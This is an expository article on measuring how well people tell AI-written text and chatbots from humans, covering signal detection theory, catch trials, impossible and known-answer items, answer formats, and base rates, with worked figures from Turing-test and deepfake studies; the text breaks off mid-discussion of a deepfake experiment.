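# Catch trials and impossible items in human evaluations of AI output

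## What a "spot the machine" study measures

In a "spot the machine" study, people judge whether a person or an AI system made a text or image, or which of the two they are talking to. Researchers run these studies to learn whether readers can recognise machine-written text, or whether a chatbot can pass for human. In a simple trial, a judge reads two short essays on the same subject, one by a student and one by a language model, and must say which the model wrote. After fifty such pairs, the researcher reports the percentage the judge got right.

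The design goes back to Alan Turing. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then gave the man's part to a computer and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The yardstick was therefore an error rate, set against the errors people make about one another. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes of questions. (By 1952 Turing was also suggesting that judges should sometimes meet a real person, so that they could not answer "machine" every time without thinking.)

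A score like 70% reflects both the judge's ability to tell the items apart and any leaning the judge has towards one answer. If a judge cannot tell the two essays apart and always picks the one on the left, that judge still scores 70% when the machine's essay is on the left in 35 of the 50 pairs. Researchers can mostly remove this problem by putting the machine's essay on each side equally often. The problem is harder to remove when judges see one essay at a time and answer "machine" or "human", because many have reason to lean towards "human", since accusing a real student of cheating feels worse than being fooled.

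### Separating skill from leaning

With single essays, every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge answers "machine" | Judge answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine item | hit | miss |
| Human item | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of machine items that the judge calls "machine", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human items that the judge calls "machine". The other two rates in the table can be calculated from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

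Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of the judge's tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that each essay strikes the judge as more or less machine-like, and that this impression is noisy because some students write like chatbots and some machine essays contain odd, human-looking phrases. The impressions from human essays form one bell curve, and those from machine essays form another that overlaps it but is centred nearer the machine-like end of the scale. The judge sets a cut-off and answers "machine" to any essay beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the cut-off.

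Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to recover both distances. The tool for this is the z-score of a proportion: the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. (In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV, in R it is qnorm.) Put the centre of the human curve at 0, the centre of the machine curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other makes k vanish:

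d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and minus one half of that is k − d′/2, which is exactly how far the cut-off lies beyond the midpoint:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to say "machine". The minus sign in the formula for c is easy to leave out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science omits it in an otherwise clear introduction to the theory, so the signs in its table of worked examples contradict the convention in its text. It is safer to recompute c from the raw rates before comparing it across studies.

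Suppose two judges each read 100 essays, half of them written by machines. One judge is balanced and answers "machine" for 50 essays. The other is reluctant to answer "machine" and calls 88 essays human.

| | Balanced judge | Reluctant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 machine essays | 30 | 11 |
| False alarms, out of 50 human essays | 20 | 1 |
| Percentage correct | 60% | 60% |
| H and F | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.22 and 0.02 |
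| z(H) and z(F) | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.77 and −2.05 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| c | 0 | 1.41 |

Both score 60%, yet on this analysis the reluctant judge is far better at telling the essays apart and loses most of that advantage by hardly ever answering "machine". With the same d′ and a cut-off at the midpoint, that judge would get about 74% right, while the balanced judge would stay at 60%. Judges with similar d′ can also get different scores. In a face-recognition example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one participant scores 84% and another 74%, and both have a d′ of about 2. The lower scorer answers "old" too readily, doing so for 98% of the faces shown earlier but also for half of the new ones.

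Still, the table is somewhat unreliable, because the reluctant judge's d′ depends on a single false alarm. With two false alarms, it would be 0.98. With none, F would be 0, which has no z-score. The usual fix is to replace 0 with half an error (0.5/50, or 0.01), which gives a d′ of 1.55. Similarly, a hit rate of 1 is lowered by half an error. Judges who strongly favor one answer produce these near-empty cells.

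The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If machine essays varied much more than human ones in how machine-like they seemed, with some glaringly artificial and others indistinguishable from a student's, the same judge could produce both columns of the table just by moving the cut-off. The machine curve would have to be about 1.76 times as wide as the human one, which is a large difference but plausible for a set of essays from several models. So d′ is safest for comparing judges or conditions whose cut-offs are fairly close. When they are far apart, collecting confidence ratings helps, because the researcher can then trace how hits and false alarms trade off over many cut-offs.

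The classic correction for guessing, which is older than d′, assumes that a judge either detects the signal or guesses blindly, and estimates the share of true detections as (H − F)/(1 − F). It gives 0.33 for the balanced judge above and 0.20 for the reluctant one, the opposite ranking from d′. If this model were right, hits would rise in a straight line with false alarms as an observer grew more willing to say "yes". Extensive testing led researchers to abandon the model, according to the National Academies, and with it the idea that the correction separates sensitivity from bias.

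This analysis requires both human and machine items. A study that shows people only machine essays and reports that they caught 40% of them has measured only H. Those people have no skill if they would also have called 40% of human essays "machine", but quite a lot if they would have called only 2% of them "machine". Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, makes this point about experiments on unconscious perception, where researchers often take an observer's "not seen" at face value and treat the stimulus as invisible. Schmidt argues that a missed stimulus need not have been invisible, because the observer might have reported it on the same evidence with a more lenient criterion. Likewise, when a judge calls a machine essay human, it shows that the essay fell short of that judge's cut-off for "machine" on that occasion, not that it is indistinguishable from human writing.

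### Where catch trials come from

Psychologists met this difficulty long before anyone evaluated AI output. Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, in 1860, and its standard experiment was to present a weak stimulus and ask whether the observer noticed it. Observers sometimes reported stimuli that were not there. In studies of touch, the experimenter pressed one or two compass points against the skin and asked how many the observer felt. Some people regularly felt two when there was only one. German researchers called the single touches *Vexirversuche*, roughly "trick trials", and the mistake a *Vexirfehler*.

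Observers can report feeling two points on most trials when only one touches the skin. Henri and Tawney studied this illusion in *Ueber die Trugwahrnehmung zweier Punkte bei der Berührung eines Punktes der Haut*, a paper from the 1890s. In some series, they touched the forearm with a single point every time, having told the observer only that there would be one point or two. One observer reported two points in 66 of 78 trials and the other in 64 of 78. When they mixed in real two-point touches, the error was somewhat less common, occurring on 46 of 76 single touches for the first observer and 29 of 38 for the second.

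Expectation played a large part. In another set of trials, Henri and Tawney showed the observer the compass beforehand, sometimes with two points and sometimes with one, and then always touched the hidden arm with one point. After seeing two points, the observers felt two in 39 of 49 trials and 40 of 51. After seeing one, they felt two in only 4 of 28 and 9 of 23.

These numbers come from only two observers, one of whom was Tawney. The paper leaves out a third, Henri, who almost never made the mistake. Tawney also found, in *The Perception of Two Points Not the Space-Threshold*, that the error was frequent in some observers and rare in others. Henri and Tawney attributed the illusion mainly to the nerves of the skin and gave expectation a secondary role, because the false second point tended to lie in a different direction depending on which spot they touched, and it sometimes appeared even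 when the observer knew there was only one. A single touch in a "one or two?" task is not quite a blank trial, since something does touch the skin, but the logic is the same. The experimenter leaves out the thing the observer is looking for and counts how often the observer reports it anyway.

For a long time, experimenters used catch trials to check their observers, not as part of the measurement. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, calls the early catch trials "primarily defensive" because they exposed people who had misunderstood the instructions or were pretending, so the experimenter knew whose data to keep. This practice reflected a belief that bias was a fault of bad observers. According to Appalachian State University's course notes, *Theory of Signal Detectability*, classical psychophysicists thought they could train bias away and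 only gradually accepted that it was probably unavoidable.

The change came from radar work in the 1950s. An operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a blip is a plane, and an operator who reports every blip will never miss one. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where mathematicians were writing about ideal signal detectors and the psychologist Wilson Tanner applied their ideas to human observers. David Green and John Swets extended the work into a general account of sensory judgement, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard text. In this approach, trials without a signal provide half the data. Galanter describes an experiment in which half the trials contain no sound and the observer wins or loses money depending on the answers. If hits pay well and false alarms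 cost little, the observer says "yes" more often, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate even though the observer's hearing has not changed.

Separating sensitivity from response bias can reverse a conclusion. In the recent study *Elevated Thresholds for Light Touch in Children With Autism*, experimenters pressed fine filaments against a palm hidden behind a screen and included catch trials among the real touches. Children with autism needed a stronger touch before they reported one. Without the catch trials, that would look like less sensitive skin. The study attributes it to more conservative decisions, with the children needing more evidence before saying yes, much as the reluctant judge does with essays.

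### Catch trials, impossible items and known-answer items

A catch trial was originally a detection trial with no signal in it, but the term now covers any trial that a researcher adds to expose guessing, bias or inattention. The original kind provides the false-alarm rate, and therefore the criterion. In a study that shows essays one at a time, the human essays serve as catch trials, so a researcher who has included enough of them needs no others. Some procedures still use catch trials as a safeguard. *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures*, a study of hearing tests on smartphones, describes a "catch out rate", the number of false alarms divided by the number of catch trials. Because earlier work had found this rate to be only about 5%, the procedure stops measuring it and restarts the test whenever a false alarm occurs. That is sensible for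 finding someone's hearing threshold, but in a "spot the machine" study it would discard the answers that show how readily people judge a text to be machine-written.

An impossible item is a trial in which every available answer is wrong, such as asking a judge which of two student-written essays a machine wrote. In a blank trial in a hearing test, by contrast, the listener can correctly answer "no". Adding "neither" to the options would likewise turn the essay question into an ordinary catch trial. Impossible items cannot measure sensitivity, because no answer is correct, but they can show what else influences judges' choices. If judges choose the left-hand essay 65% of the time, they have a habit of favoring that position. If they agree on one of the two essays, they share an idea of what machine writing looks like, and the researcher can compare the essays to work out what that idea is.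 If judges are as confident on impossible items as on real trials, their confidence is little evidence that they are right.

A known-answer item, which annotation firms call a gold item, is an easy item whose answer is certain. One example is an essay that still contains the words "As an AI language model, I cannot". A judge who calls it human was probably not reading or had the buttons mixed up. The other two devices can't establish this, because a judge who answers "human" to everything without reading will be right on every human essay, and no answer to an impossible item counts as a failure. Passing a known-answer item is almost no evidence of skill on hard ones.

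Vision testing has a close parallel. The *ISCEV and IPS guideline for the full-field stimulus test (FST)*, which measures the faintest flash a patient can see, recommends catch trials for false positives. It advises more caution with catch trials for false negatives, which use a flash that should be easy to see, because the bright flash can disturb the eye's adaptation to the dark. Blatant machine essays may well affect judges similarly, by teaching them what to look for or by making subtler machine essays seem human in comparison.

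All three devices can mislead if the study contains cues about the response the researcher expects, which psychologists call demand characteristics. Henri and Tawney had noticed this problem in earlier work by Nichols, whose observers were convinced that two points always touched the skin and reported two when there was one. The question "which of these essays did a machine write?" has the same flaw when the answer might be neither, because it implies that a machine wrote at least one of them.

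## Choosing the answer format: single items, pairs, or an option to say "both" or "neither"

Asking "which of these essays did a machine write?" is fair if every pair contains exactly one machine essay and the judges know it. A researcher can also show one essay at a time and ask "human or machine?", or show two and allow "both", "neither" or "unsure". The same people reading the same essays can get very different scores in the three formats.

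Each format also hides some information about the judge. With single items, the percentage correct mixes skill with a leaning toward one answer, although the hit and false-alarm rates can separate them. Pairs remove this leaning from the score, so the researcher never learns what it was. Extra answer options let the leaning affect the score again, and an answer of "unsure" doesn't show which way the judge would have guessed.

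### What a pair cancels and what it hides

A judge who sees a pair can compare two impressions and pick the more machine-like one. On the bell-curve model, the machine essay's impression is d′ higher on average, and both impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1. If they vary independently, their variances add, so the difference between them has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever that difference is above zero, which gives

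proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z. It gives the proportion of the area under the standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point (pnorm in R). The sensitivity for a given score is d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

When essays are judged in pairs, a judge's cut-off no longer affects the score. A judge who hates accusing students still has to flag one essay in each pair, and that reluctance applies equally to both essays. The balanced and reluctant judges in the previous section each scored 60% on single essays, but their d′ values were 0.51 and 1.28, so they should score about 64% and 82% on pairs.

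Pairs also produce higher scores from the same skill:

| d′ | Single items, cut-off at the midpoint | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

So a study that reports 76% from pairs has not found better judges than one that reports 69% from single items.

A drawback of pairs is that they don't show whether people favor one answer over the other. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) explain in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* that c is always 0 when researchers calculate it over all the items in a forced choice, because each pair receives one answer of each kind. In *Is this real?*, people who judged single face images performed at chance overall and tended to call deepfakes real. Pairs would have shown the chance performance but not the tendency, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust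 a profile photo.

With pairs, judges can be biased towards one position. If the machine is on each side equally often, this bias can lower the score but not raise it. Suppose a judge is correct in 90% of pairs with the machine on the left and 50% of pairs with it on the right. The average of 70% gives a d′ of 0.74. It is better to calculate d′ from how often the judge says "left", which is 90% of the time when that is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. This gives d′ = [z(0.90) − z(0.50)]/√2, or 0.91.

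The formula does not always predict real scores well. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, randomly assigned 529 people to hear voice clips one at a time or in pairs. Those who heard single clips called 73% of the deepfakes and 32% of the genuine recordings fake. Those rates give a d′ of 1.08, which the formula converts to 78% correct in pairs, but the people who heard pairs got 86% correct.

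The most likely reason is that both clips in a pair contained the same sentence in the same voice. An awkward sentence sounds odd in both versions, so comparing them cancels the oddity. The formula, however, assumes that a listener's impressions of the two clips are unrelated. A correlation of about 0.5 between those impressions would explain the whole gap. Pooling people with different cut-offs also lowers the single-clip d′ a little. Mai and colleagues call the pair set-up unrealistic, since someone who receives a suspicious call is unlikely to have a genuine recording of the same words.

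### Single items: the two-party Turing test

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used single items, each of which was a conversation. They recruited 402 judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then answered "human" or "AI". The partner was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write like a casual young person who uses slang and makes spelling mistakes.

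Judges answered "human" in 54% of conversations with GPT-4, 50% with GPT-3.5 and 22% with ELIZA. They gave that answer in only 67% of conversations with real people. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported similar rates from an earlier public test, with 49.7% for GPT-4 with its best prompt, 22% for ELIZA and 66% for people.

In the 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 passed because 54% was not significantly different from 50%. They preferred 50% to other benchmarks because it means judges are no better than chance at identifying machines. That would be right for pairs, but with single items, a judge who cannot tell GPT-4 from a person will call it human as often as they call people human, which here was 67% of the time. If more trusting judges had called 90% of people human, 54% would have been a clear failure for GPT-4.

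Turing's own criterion was also a comparison with people. The famous 70%, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, belongs to a separate prediction.

Calling a machine "AI" is a hit, so the hit rate is 0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for ELIZA. The false-alarm rate is the 0.33 of real people whom judges took for machines. Then:

d′ for GPT-4 = z(0.46) − z(0.33) = −0.10 + 0.44 = 0.34

d′ for ELIZA = z(0.78) − z(0.33) = 0.77 + 0.44 = 1.21

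A d′ of 0.34 means a slight ability to spot GPT-4, equivalent to about 60% correct in pairs, but the estimate is rough. Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4 with people directly and reported a significant difference (p = 0.017). However, their percentages and sample sizes imply counts of 54 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 68 out of 101 for people, which give a p-value of about 0.05 and a 95% interval for d′ from roughly 0 to 0.7. GPT-4 was clearly hard to spot, and it is unclear whether these judges could spot it better than chance.

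The study included ELIZA as a control because careless or gullible judges would also have judged GPT-4 to be human about half the time. Judges identified ELIZA as an AI in 78% of its conversations, so most of them must have been paying attention and willing to answer "AI". Even with this control, a study that can detect a d′ of 1.2 may easily miss one of 0.3.

Machines made up 301 of the 402 partners, or 75%. The instructions said only that the partner would be either a human or an AI, and each judge played once, so judges couldn't learn the proportion from experience. The proportion doesn't enter the formula for d′, because H and F each come from one kind of partner. But judges who assumed an even split may have answered "human" more readily than if they had known the proportion.

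Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a replication with undergraduates and GPT-4o in the conference version of the paper. Judges called GPT-4o human in 77% of conversations and real people in 71%. GPT-4o's rate is well above 50% but close to the rate for real people, with a d′ of −0.19.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) report in *Judging the Judges* that this replication had 395 games with machines and 221 with people, so about 64% of the partners were machines. They also gave the transcripts to 50 other participants from the same student population. These readers judged GPT-4o with the same prompt to be human 84% of the time, and real people 73% of the time, for a d′ of −0.38.

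### Pairs: the three-party Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint March 2025, published in PNAS in May 2026) had each judge chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time, side by side on a split screen. After up to five minutes, the judge chose which one was the human. Judges knew that one partner was a human and the other an AI, as Jones confirms in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

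The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness (the person being questioned), and received no feedback between rounds. As a judge, each person met four machines:

- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt
- Llama-3.1-405B with the same prompt
- one of those two models without the persona
- a weak control, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona

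The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose the persona and the models after trying five prompts and seven models. Without the persona, a model received little more than the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human.

These studies produced 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 Prolific workers to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. The workers exchanged nearly three times as many messages in these longer games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

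| Machine | Minutes | Games | Win rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 | 254 | 73% | −0.87 |
| Llama-3.1, persona | 5 | 247 | 56% | −0.21 |
| Llama-3.1, no persona | 5 | 123 | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 | 141 | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 5 | 133 | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 | 125 | 21% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 | 150 | 59% | −0.32 |
| Llama-3.1, persona | 15 | 151 | 56% | −0.21 |
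| ELIZA | 15 | 95 | 17% | 1.35 |

The d′ values are calculated from the judges' accuracy, which is 100% minus the win rate. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, accuracy is 27%, so d′ is √2 × z(0.27) = −0.87. In this format 50% is the right benchmark, because judges who cannot tell the two apart have to split their choices evenly between them, whichever way the judges lean.

Judges could again identify a weak machine, ELIZA. They chose it as the human 23% of the time, but not only from inattention. Some chose it because it didn't fit their idea of an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

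### What a score below chance means

Judges trying to tell GPT-4.5 from a person were right in only 27% of 254 games. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, and 27% is far too low to be explained by chance. The judges could therefore tell the two apart, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. Reversing every answer would have correctly identified the human 73% of the time.

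Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. A model playing a slangy introvert may fit that idea better than a real student who types carefully. They suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if given the same role.

This matters for the claim that GPT-4.5 "passed". If passing means being indistinguishable from a person, a win rate of 73% is as much of a failure as one of 27%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge the difficulty and reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine may be more convincing than most people, just as it may write better poems. This reasonably defends calling the result a success at imitation. But two people drawn at random to compete as witnesses would each win half the time on average, so GPT-4.5 did not behave like a random person. It may have resembled an unusually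 convincing one, but each participant was a witness in only four games, which is too few to show whether any individual could win 73% of the time.

A researcher who wants to know whether people can tell machines from humans should therefore test whether accuracy differs from 50% in either direction. If the question is whether people will be fooled, the direction matters, because 27% correct is much worse than 50%. Judges who perceive a difference but attach the wrong labels might improve quickly with feedback, but swapping labels wouldn't help judges who perceive no difference. The judges in this study received no feedback, so it can't show how fast they would have learned.

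Averages near 50% can also hide differences between judges. Llama's 56% in the five-minute games combines 45% among undergraduates with 65% among Prolific workers, and the second figure is significantly above chance. GPT-4.5 won most of its games in both groups (69% and 76%). If half the judges were right 75% of the time and the other half only 25%, the average would still be 50%. It is therefore worth checking whether individual judges' scores vary more than guessing would produce before concluding that nobody can tell the difference.

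### Do pairs give judges the right expectations?

Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party test is harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person instead of relying on a mental picture of how people write. The judge also knows the base rate, the share of machines among the partners, and so can't make the mistake of calling everyone human. They conclude that a machine that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a human, while a machine that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human. In support, they mention earlier three-party tests in which judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time, though those tests also used different models and prompts.

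The point about the base rate is right within the experiment, where half the partners are machines, but that proportion isn't guaranteed in ordinary life. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has one conversation, no human alongside for comparison and often no suspicion. A three-party test can show that there is a difference to notice, but not whether people would notice it in everyday messages. Jones and Bergen similarly said that their two-party test probably sets a lower bound on how often machines would deceive people who are not looking for them.

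Guaranteeing that one partner is a machine also forces judges to label one of them a machine. Whenever GPT-4.5 won, the judge had given that label to a real person. Some of those judges might have called both partners human if they had been allowed to, but the data can't show how many.

A single-item test with enough human items can show that machine and human items are indistinguishable (a d′ of 0) as well as a paired test can, provided the researcher compares the share of machine items judged human with the share of human items judged human, rather than with 50%. A 50% win rate in pairs also doesn't prove that the two kinds of item are the same. If machine essays varied more than human ones but had the same average, judges would pick each kind equally often, even though the most extreme machine essays might be easy to recognise.

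### Allowing "both", "neither" or "unsure"

Judges use "both" and "neither" to describe the items and "unsure" to describe their own uncertainty, and these two kinds of answer have different effects.

With "neither" available, a judge no longer has to compare the two essays and can ask of each one whether it is machine-like enough to accuse. The cut-off is back. Take a judge with a d′ of 1 and a moderate reluctance to say "machine" (c = 0.5), who would get 76% right in a forced choice. This judge recognises 50% of machine essays and wrongly accuses 16% of human ones. Judging each essay separately, they would answer as follows when exactly one is a machine's:

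| Answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The machine essay only (correct) | 42% |
| Neither | 42% |
| Both | 8% |
| The human essay only | 8% |

The score falls from 76% to 42% with no change in skill. A judge who still compared the essays would do better, and the researcher can't easily tell which method each person used. If every pair contains one machine essay, "neither" is also a trap, because it is never correct. The option makes sense when some pairs contain two human essays and others contain two machine essays. The researcher can then score each essay separately, counting "neither" as two "human" answers, and calculate H, F and c in the usual way.

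The case for offering "unsure" is stronger. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, object to telling undecided observers to guess, because people do not guess evenly. Some habitually choose the first item, so the data mix what they perceived with how they guess. In simulations, allowing a third answer gave more accurate estimates of observers' underlying sensitivity. Fechner and most other early psychophysicists allowed one, but it fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived. Analysing data with a third answer requires a model with two cut-offs, one on each side of a zone of indecision.

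Without such a model, researchers have to decide how to count "unsure" answers. For example, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offered "AI", "Human" and "Not sure", and coded "AI" as positive and "Human" as negative when calculating d′.

The choice can change the result. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people judged single posts and could answer "don't know". They labelled AI-altered posts "AI" 276 times and "human" 275 times, and human-written posts "AI" 48 times and "human" 144 times. The published percentages imply another 91 and 22 "don't know" answers. There are at least three ways to treat them:

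| "Don't know" answers | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Counted as "human" | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Split evenly | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The judges lean towards "human" in every row, so that finding holds however the analyst treats the "don't know" answers. But d′ changes by 0.1 depending on that choice alone, even though only 13% of the answers were "don't know". It could change much more in a study with more of them, so researchers should decide in advance how to treat these answers and publish the raw counts.

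### Which format to use

Single items are the best choice when the question is about ordinary encounters or when false accusations matter. A teacher marks one essay at a time, without a matching human essay to compare it with, and needs to know how many honest students would be wrongly suspected. Düvel and Kopiez chose single items for a similar reason when they tested whether listeners could tell a guitar amplifier from a digital simulation of it. People normally hear one recording and wonder which kind it is. Their 177 participants heard six musical excerpts, each in both versions, and judged the 12 recordings one at a time.

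Showing matched items separately is a good default for texts as well. It keeps topic and difficulty equal between human and machine texts and still lets the researcher measure whether a reader leans toward one answer. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) used 60 introductions from research papers and 60 that models had generated for the same papers. The two versions of an introduction were always at least 20 places apart, and the reader didn't know the proportion of machine texts or that the texts came in pairs. The reader got 108 of the 120 right, with six errors of each kind, so d′ was 2.56 and c was 0. The study had only one reader, so it shows that the task is possible but not whether most people could do it.

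Forced-choice pairs are better for testing whether judges can perceive any difference, or for ranking several models when judges vary widely in how much they favor one answer. The judges must know that each pair contains exactly one machine text. Düvel and Kopiez note that pairs need slightly fewer participants than single items for the same statistical power, but each pair takes twice as much reading, which matters for long texts. When the essays are unmatched and judges perform near chance and favor neither answer, 100 pairs and 200 single essays estimate d′ about equally well.

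"Both" and "neither" belong in studies of situations where people face a set of items without knowing the mix, such as a moderator looking at several new accounts, and only if all the combinations occur. To identify guesses, it is usually simpler to require an answer and then ask how confident the participant is. Jones and Bergen did this in the three-party test with a slider that had "total guess" at its midpoint. Every answer still counts towards d′, and the analyst can check whether the result changes when guesses are excluded.

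## Setting the share of machine items and deciding what to tell judges

A researcher who shows judges one essay at a time must decide what share of the essays will be machine-written. Half is the usual choice, as it is in the older fields of lie-detection and eyewitness research. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls the 50–50 split of lies and truths "ubiquitous". Most eyewitness experiments put the guilty suspect in half of the police lineups, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*.

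An even split between human and machine essays gives the researcher equal numbers for estimating H and F, which helps keep d′ precise. It also makes scores easy to interpret, because someone who can't tell the essays apart will average 50% whichever answer they prefer. With 20% machine essays, the same person could score 80% by answering "human" every time. But a teacher or moderator may face a very different mix, and changing the mix can alter both the score and the judge's cut-off.

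### The best cut-off for a given share

If machines wrote a share p of the essays, a judge who knows this should put the odds that an essay is machine-written at p/(1 − p) before reading it. After reading it, the judge should multiply those odds by the probability that a machine essay would give the same impression, divided by the probability that a human essay would.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers the case where both sources are equally likely. The best rule is then to pick the source that gives the text the higher probability, which means answering "machine" whenever the logarithm of the ratio of machine to human probability is above 0. The threshold changes if the split between sources is uneven.

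On the bell-curve model, an impression x has a height of e^(−(x − d′)²/2) on the machine curve and e^(−x²/2) on the human curve, leaving out a constant that the two share. The logarithm of their ratio is d′x − d′²/2, or d′(x − d′/2). Adding the logarithm of the starting odds gives the odds after reading:

log odds of a machine = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d′(x − d′/2)

A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "machine" when this total is above 0. That happens when x − d′/2, the distance of the impression from the midpoint between the curves, is greater than ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. Since the criterion is the distance from the midpoint to the cut-off,

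ideal c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

With an even split, the logarithm is 0 and the best cut-off is at the midpoint. As machine essays become rarer, the best cut-off moves towards the machine-like end. It moves further for less skilled judges, because their impressions are weaker evidence to weigh against the starting odds.

| Share of machine essays | Ideal c, hits and false alarms if d′ = 1 | Ideal c, hits and false alarms if d′ = 2 |
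|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0; 69% and 31% | 0; 84% and 16% |
| 20% | 1.39; 19% and 3% | 0.69; 62% and 5% |
| 10% | 2.20; 4% and under 1% | 1.10; 46% and 2% |
| 1% | 4.60; almost none of either | 2.30; 10% and under 0.1% |

With a d′ of 1 and 10% machine essays, the "ideal" judge in this table misses 96% of the machine essays and scores 90.1%, barely above the 90% for answering "human" every time. The judge misses so many because the rule counts both kinds of error equally. If missing a machine essay is k times as bad as wrongly accusing a student, the best criterion becomes [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k]/d′. With 20% machine essays and k = 4, the two logarithms cancel and the cut-off returns to the midpoint. If a false accusation is the worse error, k is below 1 and the judge should be even more reluctant to answer "machine". So a judge who departs from the ideal c has not necessarily made a mistake.

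### The linear rule for accuracy

Lie-detection researchers met the effect of the mix on scores long ago. In Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, the psychology runs as follows. People judge more than half of all messages to be honest, so they are right about truths more often than about lies, and their overall accuracy rises with the share of truths. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine turned this into a formula, which in the terms used here is

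accuracy = p·H + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The balanced and reluctant judges from the opening section both scored 60% on an even split. If their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, their scores with other mixes would be:

| Share of machine essays | Balanced judge | Reluctant judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 37% |

The slope of the line is H + F − 1, which is zero when the criterion is zero. A judge's score therefore depends partly on the share of machine essays, unless the judge favors neither answer. Levine warns that conclusions about accuracy "do not generalize across base-rates".

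*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) supports the general trend with three experiments, of 120, 205 and 243 participants, that varied the share of lies in an interactive task. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held both for people who took part in the interaction and for those who only watched.

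The formula is true by definition if H and F come from the same mix as the accuracy. Using old rates to forecast accuracy in a new mix, however, assumes that H and F stay the same. A rising line doesn't prove that they do, since accuracy would also rise if judges became more trusting as lies became rarer. The theory behind the formula holds that people who presume honesty hardly react to deception, which makes the assumption plausible for everyday conversation. Supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, reply that people do sense whether others are being truthful. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* argues the formula's side of this dispute. More direct evidence on judges who know they are looking for fakes shows that both rates change.

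### What happened when deepfakes became rarer

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, varied the share of deepfakes in a set of videos. Participants recruited through Prolific watched silent 12-second clips of single faces and called each one real or fake. One group saw 100 clips, half of them fake. For another group, only 20% were fake. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, so they could estimate the share of fakes.

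The results section gives 180 people per condition, but the study's total of 913 participants across ten conditions implies about 90, as do the degrees of freedom in its statistical tests.

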